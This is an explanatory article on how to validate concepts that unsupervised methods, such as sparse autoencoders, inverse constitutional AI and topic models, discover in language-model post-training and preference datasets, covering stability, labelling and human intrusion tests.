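# Validating Unsupervised Concept Discovery in Post-Training Datasets

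## Post-training data and the need to check discovered concepts

Unsupervised concept discovery methods find recurring patterns in a large collection of text without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. A person or a language model then gives each pattern a short name, such as "refuses the request" or "uses emojis". Researchers now run these methods on post-training data, which shape how language models behave. A convincing name can still be wrong, and the pattern it describes may disappear when someone runs the program again or may reflect the program more than the text. Validation means checking which names are trustworthy.

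A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, its developers then turn it into an assistant with particular skills, manners and limits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes this as the main stage at which a model's behaviour takes shape.

Some post-training data is instruction data, which pairs each prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A record might contain the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" and a few friendly sentences about sunlight. Training on such a record, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce that answer and others like it. The record contains no worse answer for comparison.

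Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two or more responses, and a judgment of which response is better. Language models usually write the responses, and people usually judge them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response says yes, because it is meat in a split roll. The other opens with two emojis and says it depends on individual beliefs. An annotator who picks the second response might like its even-handedness or its emojis, or might just disagree with the first response about hot dogs, but the record doesn't include the reason.

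### Why developers want to look before they train

That missing reason matters because training rewards whatever goes along with winning. Bhalla and colleagues set this out in mathematical form. In the standard method, training maximises a reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result of such training is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

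where π₀ is the starting model's probability for the response, π\* is the trained model's, the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward is one number, but it stands for many properties of a response at once. If those properties are statistically independent, the logarithm of the new probability is the logarithm of the old one plus a separate term for each property (and a constant that depends only on the prompt). Properties that nobody meant to reward get their terms too. If the winning responses in a dataset happen to contain more bullet points, the trained model will tend to write more bullet points.

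Developers often discover such side effects late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses that did not use it. Staff then found creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause.

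Post-training data can also teach models unsafe behaviour. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by about 31 percentage points, after controlling for length, and that the votes against refusals often favour toxic content. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, it became worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) than it had been after supervised fine-tuning alone.

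One older way to study such data is to train a reward model to predict preference judgments. It can predict fairly well which response will win, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers can also list candidate concepts, such as length, politeness or flattery, and test each one, but this only covers the concepts they list. Probably no one would have listed goblins in advance, which is why methods that propose the concepts themselves are useful.

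### Embeddings, topic models and random seeds

Many of these methods start from a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To capture how two responses differ, Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's. No one can read the difference directly from the resulting numbers, so the researchers pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses them in terms of a few separate features.

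An embedding may not represent what a researcher needs. Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the construct validity of text embeddings with application to survey questions*, treat embeddings as measurements that need validating, and compare how well different embedding models represent survey questions. The same concern applies to concept discovery. If an embedding model barely represents sarcasm, any method that works from its output will find little sarcasm, however much the dataset contains.

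A topic model is an earlier tool for a similar job, and it works from counts of words. It treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a probability distribution over words. One topic might give high probability to "troop", "war" and "Iraq", another to "tax", "relief" and "deduct". A speech about paying for the war could then be 70% the first topic and 30% the second. In symbols, the probability of word w in document d is

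p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) · φ(k, w)

where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the document and φ(k, w) is the probability of the word under that topic. Nobody supplies the topics. The fitting procedure searches for values of θ and φ that account well for the words in the collection, and the researcher then looks at the results and names each topic.

Grimmer (2010), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Topic Model for Political Texts*, fitted a related model to more than 24,000 press releases that US Senate offices issued in 2007. In his model, each release belongs to a single topic, and the mixture describes how a senator divides attention among topics. He chose 43 topics, including food safety and the Iraq war.

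The search for topics usually starts from random numbers. A number called the random seed determines which ones the computer draws, so reusing a seed reproduces the same start. Different starts can lead to different topics. Grimmer ran his procedure from 100 starts and kept the run that scored best on the model's own criterion. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how many of his 43 topics would also have appeared in the other 99 runs.

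### Real, stable, meaningful

A discovery method learns features, each a single unnamed numerical dimension. A feature with a label is a concept, which is a claim that something is present in the data. How far to trust that claim depends on the answers to three questions.

A discovered concept is real if it reflects a pattern in the data and not in the method. This is hard to judge because the methods return as many concepts as the user requests. Grimmer tried numbers of topics from 5 to 85. With too few, distinct issues were combined into one topic, and with too many, several topics covered the same issue. A researcher who saw only the 85-topic result might conclude that senators had more separate concerns than they did.

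A stable concept survives reruns and reasonable changes of setting. Grimmer gives an example of instability. On 31 July 2007 the two senators from New Jersey, Frank Lautenberg and Robert Menendez, issued a joint press release about the reporting of toxic waste. When Grimmer grouped each senator's releases separately with an older clustering method, Lautenberg's copy landed in a group about bureaucratic regulation and Menendez's in a group about economic growth. The text was identical, but each copy was clustered with a different set of releases. The same could easily happen when a developer analyses a preference dataset alone and later as part of a larger mixture.

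To be meaningful, a concept has to be understandable to people, and its label has to be true of the texts. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, describe a topic from senators' Facebook posts whose top words include "health", "care", "access", "affordable" and "services". The topic could be about healthcare or reproductive rights, and the words alone don't show which. The choice of label matters because finding that women in the legislature talk more about healthcare is quite different from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights. Concepts found in preference data can be mislabeled in the same way. The concepts that Movva and colleagues report for LMArena include refusing the user's request, which carries a penalty of 31 points, and claiming to be able to generate images instead of admitting that it can't, which carries a penalty of about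 3. Both involve a chatbot that declines or fails to decline, so a loose label such as "says no" would blur a strong dislike of refusals with a much weaker reaction to false promises.

A concept can pass one validation check and fail another. For example, a quirk of the embedding model will reappear with every new seed, so the resulting concept will be stable but still an artefact. A good label is also weak evidence of stability, since the topics from any single run tend to read well.

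### What topic modellers already know about checking

In traditional content analysis, researchers define a category, write a codebook with fixed rules for assigning texts to it, and train people to apply those rules before counting anything. A topic model instead finds the categories and assigns texts to them in one step. Ying and colleagues argue that because the fitting process does nothing to justify an interpretation, confidence has to come from checks that researchers make afterwards. They add that most topic models are used in only one article. Each team therefore validates its own model from scratch, whereas political scientists tested NOMINATE, a measure of legislators' ideology based on their votes, at length before using it in thousands of studies.

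Concept discovery in post-training data has the same two features. Movva and colleagues, for example, train a separate autoencoder on each of their seven datasets, so a concept validated on one has not been validated on the next. Topic models are therefore the right precedent, even though the newer methods work differently and often describe differences between two responses rather than single documents.

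The early users of topic models in political science developed four kinds of check, and they still make a good starting list:

- *Semantic validity*: the texts in a topic share a meaning. Grimmer read ten randomly chosen releases from each topic, and those in one group all dealt with the nomination of judges.
- *Convergent validity*: the topic agrees with other measures of the same thing. Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) compared topics from village assemblies in India with survey responses from people who had observed the meetings.
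- *Predictive validity*: the topic responds to outside events as it should. The two days in 2007 with the most press releases on immigration were the days of the two Senate votes on whether to end debate on an immigration bill.
- *Hypothesis validity*: the topic is of use in testing a theory. Grimmer's measure bears out the expectation that senators talk more about the issues of the committees they chair.

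For the predictive check, Grimmer followed Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), who built a topic model of legislative speech in *How to Analyze Political Attention with Minimal Assumptions and Costs*. Semantic validity bears mostly on whether a concept is meaningful. The convergent and predictive checks are evidence that it is real, because an artefact of the method would not be expected to spike on the day of a vote. The four checks reveal little about stability, because a researcher could run all of them on the results from one lucky seed.

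Checking hypothesis validity can also lead to circular reasoning. If a developer accepts the concept "refuses the request" because it predicts votes on LMArena, they cannot use the same votes as new evidence about how users react to refusals.

### How often researchers show their checks

To see how political scientists validate topic models, Ying and colleagues collected all 20 articles containing the phrase "topic model" that three leading journals published from January 2018 to January 2021. Nineteen listed the top words for at least some topics. Four reported fit statistics, which either measure how well the model predicts unseen text or approximate human judgment, for example by counting how often a topic's top words occur in the same document. Five reported bespoke validation, a check of what a topic means that is designed for the particular study. Only one article did all three, and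 twelve gave just word lists.

Word lists are weak evidence of what a topic measures. In one article, the top word stems for a topic about the European debt crisis included "eurozone" and "greec", which fit the topic, but also "year" and "last", which could fit any topic, and "auster" and "deficit", which fit two of the article's other topics better. Even checks designed for a specific article often covered few topics. One article tested 2 of its 450 topics against outside events, and another tested 1 of 46. The count is limited because it covers only reported checks and includes some authors who were not using topics as measurements. Many authors surely read far more documents than they mention, but readers cannot evaluate unreported checks.

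Four years later, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) published a much larger review, *Beyond standardization*, covering 789 studies that appeared between 2004 and March 2022. They recorded everything the studies' authors presented as validation and counted 445 methods. Merging near-duplicates left 138, and dropping the rare ones left 32, which they sorted into eight groups.

| Group | What researchers do | Share of studies |
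|---|---|---|
| Model comparison | Fit several models or settings and choose among them | 61.2% |
| Internal qualitative inspection | Judge the topics from the model's own output | 54.2% |
| Error-rate analysis | Compare assignments with known answers, often hand-coded | 44.5% |
| Downstream tasks | See how well the topics serve a later analysis | 40.6% |
| Information-theory metrics | Compute statistics such as how well the model predicts text | 24.2% |
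| External qualitative inspection | Compare topics with events, theory or other outside knowledge | 22.4% |
| Distinctiveness of top words | Score the quality and uniqueness of each topic's top words | 22.3% |
| Similarity and distance metrics | Measure how far apart topics, documents or words lie | 8.4% |

Model comparison, the most common entry in the ranking, is not enough on its own, because choosing the better of two models requires some other test of what "better" means. Fewer than a quarter of the studies check results against outside knowledge, a category that would include Grimmer's immigration spikes. Researchers who use topic models to answer social questions compare them with known answers far less often (22.7%) than those who develop the models (60.2%).

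The average study used about three of the eight groups, but researchers did not settle on a shared combination. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues measured the variety of pairings with information entropy, which would have fallen if certain pairs had become standard. It stayed roughly level for a decade. They included only papers that contain some form of the word "valid", so their sample probably makes the field look better than it is, and the review cannot show how many researchers skip validation altogether.

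Ying and colleagues want ready-made tests that anyone can run and report, such as intrusion tasks, in which people try to spot the item that does not belong. They offer these as a supplement to bespoke checks, which they still consider best. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues suspect that a universal standard is a mistake, because a topic model that summarises documents well may be poor at tracking themes over time. They want researchers to choose checks that suit their purpose and explain the choice. This objection is weaker for post-training data, because developers analyse these datasets for a fairly narrow set of purposes, chiefly to predict what a model will learn and to decide what to remove or relabel. They can also train a model on the data and see whether the prediction comes true, a test that has no equivalent in the study of Senate press releases.

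## How unsupervised methods turn post-training data into named concepts

Researchers validate a concept by looking for mistakes, and where they look depends on how the method produced the concept. Movva and colleagues' method, known as WIMHF after their paper's title, is a good first example because its steps are easy to separate. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applies the same design to preference judgments made by language models.

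### What a preference dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues describe each record in a preference dataset as the result of three random draws:

Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y is the preference judgment, which is 1 if response A is better and 0 if response B is better. An annotator often writes the prompt.

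The response distribution, Pr(r_A, r_B | p), determines the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses differ. If both responses to each prompt always share the same outlook, whether secular or traditional, annotators never choose between the two outlooks, so the dataset can't show which one they favour, however many judgments it contains. The judgment distribution, Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p), captures the expressed preferences, which are the differences that correlate with a response being preferred.

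Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the responses matter. Annotators for both were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 different language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice.

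This makes a null result hard to interpret. If politeness doesn't predict the judgments in some dataset, the annotators may not care about politeness, or the responses may all have been equally polite. Developers can find out which by studying the responses alone, before they pay anyone to judge them.

### Turning two responses into 32 numbers

WIMHF uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts B's list from A's to get the difference, e_Δ. The subtraction removes much of what the responses share. In the hot dog example, both responses are about sandwiches, so e_Δ should mostly reflect the emojis, the hedging and the disagreement over the answer.

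The sparse autoencoder that rewrites e_Δ has an encoder and a decoder:

z = S(W · e_Δ + b)

ê_Δ = V · z + c

The encoder multiplies the 1,536 numbers by a table of learned weights, W, and adds a constant, b. This gives 32 values, one for each feature, and the sparsity rule S sets most of them to zero. The decoder approximates the original difference from the remaining values. Each column of V is a direction in embedding space, so the rebuilt difference ê_Δ is a sum of a few directions, each scaled by the value of its feature, plus a constant, c. Training adjusts all these weights to bring ê_Δ as close as possible to e_Δ across the dataset.

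The sparsity rule, called BatchTopK, works on a whole batch of pairs. To leave an average of 4 active features per pair in a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 strongest of the 3,200 values and sets the rest to zero. A pair of very different responses may therefore use seven features, while a pair of near-copies uses just one. After training, a learned threshold selects the active features for each pair separately. Limiting the number of active features makes them readable. If all 32 were available for every pair, the autoencoder could spread "uses emojis" over a dozen of them. With about four, it reconstructs pairs better if a common difference has its own feature.

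Movva and colleagues changed the standard autoencoder design by letting features take negative values. A positive value means response A shows more of something, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the feature doesn't separate them. Standard autoencoders set negative values to zero, and here they tended to learn the same concept twice, once for each response. The researchers also train the first 8 features to rebuild the difference between the responses without the other features, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow patterns.

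Movva and colleagues used 32 features, far fewer than the tens of thousands that researchers use to study the inside of a language model. They chose 32 because larger autoencoders produced a higher share of redundant or poorly described features, though they admit that this is a judgment call. On Community Alignment, 32 features gave 24 distinct, usable concepts, and 128 features gave 72.

The autoencoder's input does not include the prompt, so refusing to help with a burglary and refusing to help with a cake can look much alike. Adding the prompt barely improved predictions of the judgments on average, although it helped more on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Embeddings also carry little information about whether an answer is right, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Their results therefore cannot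 show whether annotators reward correctness on such questions.

The main danger at this stage is a feature that mixes ideas. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so if responses that mention social justice also tend to mention the environment, using one feature for both is efficient. One feature in Community Alignment is labeled "omits social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes". If annotators like one of those themes and dislike another, this feature will hide that difference.

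### Naming a feature from five pairs

To label a feature, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and asks GPT-5, a language model, what distinguishes the two responses. GPT-5 has to give a short, concrete description of response A ("is helpful" is too vague). Sometimes the description has to be a negation, because if all the B responses discuss the environment and none of the A responses do, the right label is "does not discuss the environment". This is why so many WIMHF labels describe an absence, such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking". WIMHF repeats the process with five different samples and keeps the label that best predicts the feature's values on other pairs.

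The instructions also tell GPT-5 that the responses in every pair "differ along a single feature axis". This is false for a mixed feature, but GPT-5 must suggest exactly one description and cannot answer that there are two axes or none, so a mixed feature can still get a clear label.

Even a clean feature can get a misleading label, because the five pairs GPT-5 sees are all extreme examples. On LMArena, the feature labeled "refuses user's request" is active in 16% of pairs. Its strongest values might come from flat refusals and its weaker ones from answers that only add a warning. GPT-5 would then see only the refusals, and its label would be wrong for much of the data it is supposed to describe. Wedgwood and colleagues sample even more narrowly, using only the five pairs with the largest values.

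### Filtering the labels and finding the winners

WIMHF next tests each label's fidelity, meaning how well the label reproduces the feature's values on new pairs. An LLM judge reads pairs that weren't used in the naming step and decides which response in each pair fits the label better. The method keeps the label if the judge's answers have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's values. A statistically significant correlation can still be weak, so this filter also lets through labels that fit their features only loosely.

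Up to here, the method has ignored the preference judgments. It even learns from ties, where the annotator preferred neither response. The judgments enter only in the last step, when Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature that survived the filter:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ_Δ)

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count between the responses, α is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β_j measures how strongly feature j is associated with winning when length is held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies the odds that response A wins by exp(β_j). Converting this effect into a change in win rate gives the 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena. Of the 32 features for LMArena, 22 had labels that passed the filter, and 7 of those predicted the judgments.

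A regression like this can easily pick up something that merely correlates with what annotators care about. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The annotators seem to have rejected these responses because they missed the point of the request, rather than out of dislike for environmentalism. Movva and colleagues note that 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, one user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event and gets advice about thrift shopping, and another wants to build a first website and gets advice about renewable energy. Without the prompt, it is hard for the autoencoder to represent whether a response is relevant.

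The finding is still useful, because a model trained on this data might avoid the topic of sustainability even when a user asks about it. However, reporting the coefficient as a fact about the annotators' politics would be a mistake.

### Asking a language model for principles

A more direct way to find out why a response won is to ask a language model. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards: they start from the judgments and search for the constitution that best reproduces them. Formally, they look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

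agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o stands for the original judgments and p_M(c) for the judgments that language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of judgments that match. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair and its winner and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method embeds the principles and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k groups around k centres.
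3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant".
5. The method discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

WIMHF learns a feature and then describes it in words. This method starts with the words and uses the votes in step 4 to supply the numbers, so no label can misdescribe an earlier feature. The risk is in the proposals. A language model that knows the winner can nearly always find a plausible reason, and probably a familiar one like clarity or politeness. It may never propose something as odd as a fondness for goblins. Movva and colleagues found that these principles tended to be broader than their own concepts. The method also gives no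 information about measurable preferences, since every proposal begins with a judgment.

Grouping can also lose good ideas. If a precise principle is grouped with several vague ones, it survives only if the random draw selects it. Findeis and colleagues therefore advise against using too few groups. They also describe a constitution as a "lossy" and non-unique summary, so even when one list works, a quite different list might work as well.

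Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that many of the proposed principles were so narrow that they applied to almost no pairs. Others were so vague that the model reading them had to make the decision itself. A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, for instance when one response is more accurate and the other is shorter. With the principles held fixed, a language model's overall verdict and a simple majority vote among the principles agreed on only 73% of pairs. If a constitution reproduces the judgments well, that may therefore be partly due to the model that interprets it.

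*From Weights to Words* (2026), a newer, related method, uses language models to condense stated reasons into a set number of dimensions, each with a name, a summary and a description of its low and high ends. Describing both ends improves on a label like "doesn't emphasize tech solutions", which leaves readers to guess what the response does emphasise.

### Looking inside the model before training it

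WIMHF's embedding model is separate from the model that a developer plans to train. Bhalla and colleagues instead run each prompt and response through a version of the model to be trained and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). They want to describe the data using concepts that the model already represents, because training may strengthen or weaken those concepts.

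Their sparse autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so it tends to split one idea into several features, while WIMHF's might mix several ideas in one feature. For example, bold text in a web page and bold text in a scientific manuscript might get separate features. To recover broader behaviours, the researchers group features that activate in similar patterns and treat each group as one concept.

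One part of the pipeline connects kinds of prompt to kinds of response. It first reduces each text to one value per feature, such as the highest value that the feature reaches at any token. For each pair, it then subtracts the rejected response's values from the chosen response's values. Averaging over a group of features, after adjusting for each feature's usual level and spread, gives a score u_m, which shows how much more the chosen response expresses response concept m. Finally, for each prompt concept k, the researchers compute

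Δ(k, m) = mean of u_m where the prompt strongly expresses k − mean of u_m in all other pairs

This is useful for analyzing refusals. An average over the whole dataset might show that chosen responses refuse more often, but the extra refusals could be of dangerous requests or of harmless requests for advice. A developer would want to keep the first kind and remove the second, and WIMHF's single coefficient for refusals cannot distinguish them.

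Another part of the pipeline starts from the responses and sorts roughly 247,000 pairs from Dolci into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which response won. It then checks whether a concept is more common on the winning side inside a group than outside it. Ignoring the winner when sorting avoids a circular result, because groups built from differences between winners and losers would inevitably show such differences. The comparison with pairs outside the group matters because longer responses activate more features, so if the chosen responses are generally longer, nearly every concept will look preferred.

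Pairing 814 groups of response features with 512 groups of pairs gives more than 400,000 combinations to search, and some will look impressive by chance. The researchers keep a combination only if its effect points the same way in two halves of the data. This is a weak test, since pure noise would pass about half the time. They also rank combinations by the smaller of the two effects, which gives better protection against flukes.

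A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, writes the labels. For each group of pairs, it sees 30 prompts from near the group's centre and 20 chosen at random, which should be more representative than the five extreme examples that WIMHF uses. The statistical tests don't use the labels, so a bad label can't distort a test, but it can mislead readers. Grouping features can also go wrong, because features that are active together don't always share a meaning. For example, an apology often accompanies a refusal, and a group that contains both may get a label that mentions only one.

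### Instruction data has no loser

An instruction dataset has only one answer r to each prompt p, so its distribution is Pr(p) · Pr(r | p), with no second response to subtract and no preference judgment to predict. In preference data, subtraction largely cancels out the topic because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. In instruction data the topic remains, so a method that groups answers by their embeddings will probably find "cooking" and "Python" long before it finds "flatters the user".

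Many methods for post-training data focus on what users ask for. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each query in a collection of open instruction datasets, without giving it a fixed list of tags. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants such as "information request" and "request for information". Dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541. Standardising their format and word endings left 7,157, and merging tags with similar embeddings left 6,587. The researchers then combined tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

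This cleaning makes the tags manageable, but a cut-off that removes noise will also remove tags for rare, dangerous requests. A bigger limitation is that the tags describe queries, not answers. Two datasets with the same questions would get the same tags even if the answers in one frequently mentioned goblins.

*Clio* (2024) presents a system for exploring real conversations with AI assistants, which have much the same form as instruction data. A language model first describes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. The system then embeds these descriptions, groups them with k-means and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, for instance from "Writing assistance" down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy". The choice of aspect limits what the system can find. Descriptions of tasks will produce groups of tasks, so a developer who wants to find flattery has to request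 descriptions of the assistant's manner. Developers therefore still have to do some of the guessing that unsupervised discovery was meant to avoid.

Bhalla and colleagues have since adapted their pipeline to instruction data. They found a much larger cluster of questionable fan fiction there than in the preference data, which may help explain why filtering the preference data alone did not eliminate the behaviour.

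Most checks on a concept still work for instruction data, with some changes. The main loss is the link to preference judgments.

| Question about a concept | Preference data | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| Do its examples share one idea? | People look for a common difference between responses | People look for a common property of single answers or prompts |
| Does the label fit? | A judge decides which response fits it better | A judge decides whether the text fits it |
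| Does it survive a new random seed? | Researchers rerun the method | Researchers rerun the method |
| Does it go along with winning? | Researchers regress the judgments on it | No such test exists, though they can compare source datasets |
| Does a model learn it? | Developers train on the pairs and look for a shift towards the winners | Developers train on the answers and look for imitation |

Lu and colleagues tried simple versions of the first two checks. GPT-4 judged every tag correct for 96.1% of sampled queries, and judged that a tag kept the same meaning across queries in 86.6% of sampled cases. Three people also reviewed 40 of the cases, and a majority approved each one.

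Without judgments, developers also lose a convenient way to decide which concepts to examine first. In preference data, they can start with the concepts that have the largest effect on which response wins. In instruction data, they can rank concepts by frequency, but this puts rare behaviours, including dangerous ones, at the bottom of the list.

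## Testing whether people see one idea in a concept's examples

A language model will suggest a label for almost any group of texts, even one with nothing in common, and many people will too if told that the texts belong together. Researchers therefore test whether a group is coherent, meaning that people see one shared idea in it, by adding an example from outside the group and checking whether people can spot it, rather than by asking what the idea is.

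### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced this test for topic models. In word intrusion, a rater sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong:

dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Most people quickly choose "apple", because the other words are all animals. If the words are "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six.

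Five of the six words are the topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another one. Without the second condition, the intruder would often be an obscure word, and raters could pick it out for that reason alone. The score for topic k, called model precision, is the share of raters who find the intruder:

MPₖ = (1/S) · Σₛ 1(iₖ,ₛ = ωₖ)

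Here S is the number of raters, iₖ,ₛ is the word that rater s picks, ωₖ is the real intruder, and 1(·) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Wrong answers can be useful too. One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

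Topic intrusion tests whether the topics fit the documents. A rater reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document, and the other, the intruder, is chosen at random from those with small shares. The rater has to identify the intruder, and a random guess is right 25% of the time.

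Chang and colleagues scored this task with topic log odds, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily if the model is confident that the chosen topic belongs:

TLO = (1/S) · Σₛ [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen by rater s)]

where θ is a topic's share of the document. The best possible score is 0. If the true intruder has a 1% share and a rater picks a topic with a 20% share, that answer scores log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

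A model can score well under this rule even when raters often miss the intruder. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, built a crude model by grouping words with similar embeddings. It gave every topic nearly the same share of every document, so even wrong answers scored close to 0. Its topic log odds were nearly perfect, at −0.12 for news articles and −0.10 for a mixed collection of British texts, but raters found the intruder only 39% and 48% of the time. The share of correct answers is therefore a safer measure.

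The original experiment covered three kinds of topic model, two text collections and up to 150 topics per model. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen text best, but people found its topics the hardest to make sense of. A model that fits the data well can therefore still have incoherent topics.

### Choosing among four sets of four words

Ying and colleagues adapted these tasks for political scientists and tested them on 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. They fitted five topic models. Three had 10, 50 and 100 topics. They made the other two flawed on purpose, stopping a 10-topic model after a single round of fitting and giving the other 500 topics, far too many for such short posts.

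They used a five-word version of word intrusion (chance rate 20%), a version of topic intrusion (25%), and a new task in which the rater chooses among four sets of four words:

- judge, legal, supreme, rights
- court, voting, confirmation, nominee
- veterans, serve, fight, overseas
- jury, decision, nomination, citizens

Three of the sets come from one topic and the fourth, the intruder, comes from another, so a random guess finds the intruder 25% of the time. In this example, the three sets are about judicial nominations and the intruder is about veterans.

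Ying and colleagues recommend the new task mainly because the two older ones were often too hard. If raters struggle even with good topics, their scores can't separate good models from bad ones. In the new task, raters see twelve words from the real topic instead of four, which gives them more evidence. The words are also drawn at random from the top twenty, so the result depends less on which words are in the top eight. The new task separated the unfinished model from the others more clearly, and it ranked the five models in the same order as a measure of how well they predict unseen text. That agreement is weak support, given what Chang and colleagues had found.

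Trained online workers completed 500 tasks for each model and task type, then Ying and colleagues posted the same tasks again. Results from the two rounds did not differ significantly for any model and task type. The unfinished model ranked last on all three task types, even though its word lists looked reasonable at first glance, and the 500-topic model ranked below the 100-topic model on all three. On the recommended task, workers found the intruder nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model.

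The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n tasks is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 500, this gives 3.1 percentage points, and pooling the two batches reduces it to 2.2. This is precise enough to compare models, and a batch of 500 cost only $25 to $60.

However, a developer usually wants to know whether one particular concept is coherent. Spreading 500 tasks over 100 topics leaves five per topic, which is too few to say much about any of them. Movva and colleagues learn 32 features from each preference dataset, so the same 500 tasks would give about 16 per feature and a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Reducing each feature's margin to 10 points would take about 50 tasks per feature, or 1,600 in total.

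There is also no standard passing score, and Ying and colleagues warn against setting one because technical documents may produce low scores even when the topics are good. Raters should clearly beat the chance rate, but beyond that, scores are most useful for comparing models or features on the same data.

### Scores meant to replace the raters

Human raters are slow and cost money, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

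NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) · P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

P(w₁) is the share of short stretches of text that contain the first word, and P(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both. Suppose each word appears in 1% of stretches. If the words are unrelated, they appear together in about 0.01% of stretches, and the score is 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, the score is 0.74. A topic's coherence score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words, usually with counts from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia.

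Early studies found that NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgments, and researchers who developed topic models largely stopped collecting those judgments. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers claiming that newer models based on neural networks produced better topics. None of the papers included a systematic human evaluation. The evidence that NPMI agreed with people came from older models, whose topics often look quite different from those of neural models.

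Hoyle and colleagues then compared one older model and two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least 15 raters per topic. One of the neural models clearly had the best NPMI scores, but the human results were much less clear. That model did somewhat better on word intrusion, while the older model did better when people rated the topics directly. All three had intrusion scores between about 70% and 80%. The researchers also simulated comparisons between models by drawing random sets of topics. Even for the best automated score, about a fifth of the significant differences it indicated did not appear in the human judgments.

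This is partly because rare technical words tend to appear together, which gives them a high NPMI. Raters said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the model with the highest NPMI.

Word intrusion can also give a coherent topic a low score. One topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23% of raters found its intruder, not far above the 17% expected by chance. Yet the topic makes sense to people who know that the *Times* prints property listings. A low score may therefore mean that the raters don't know the data, or that a list of words leaves out too much context.

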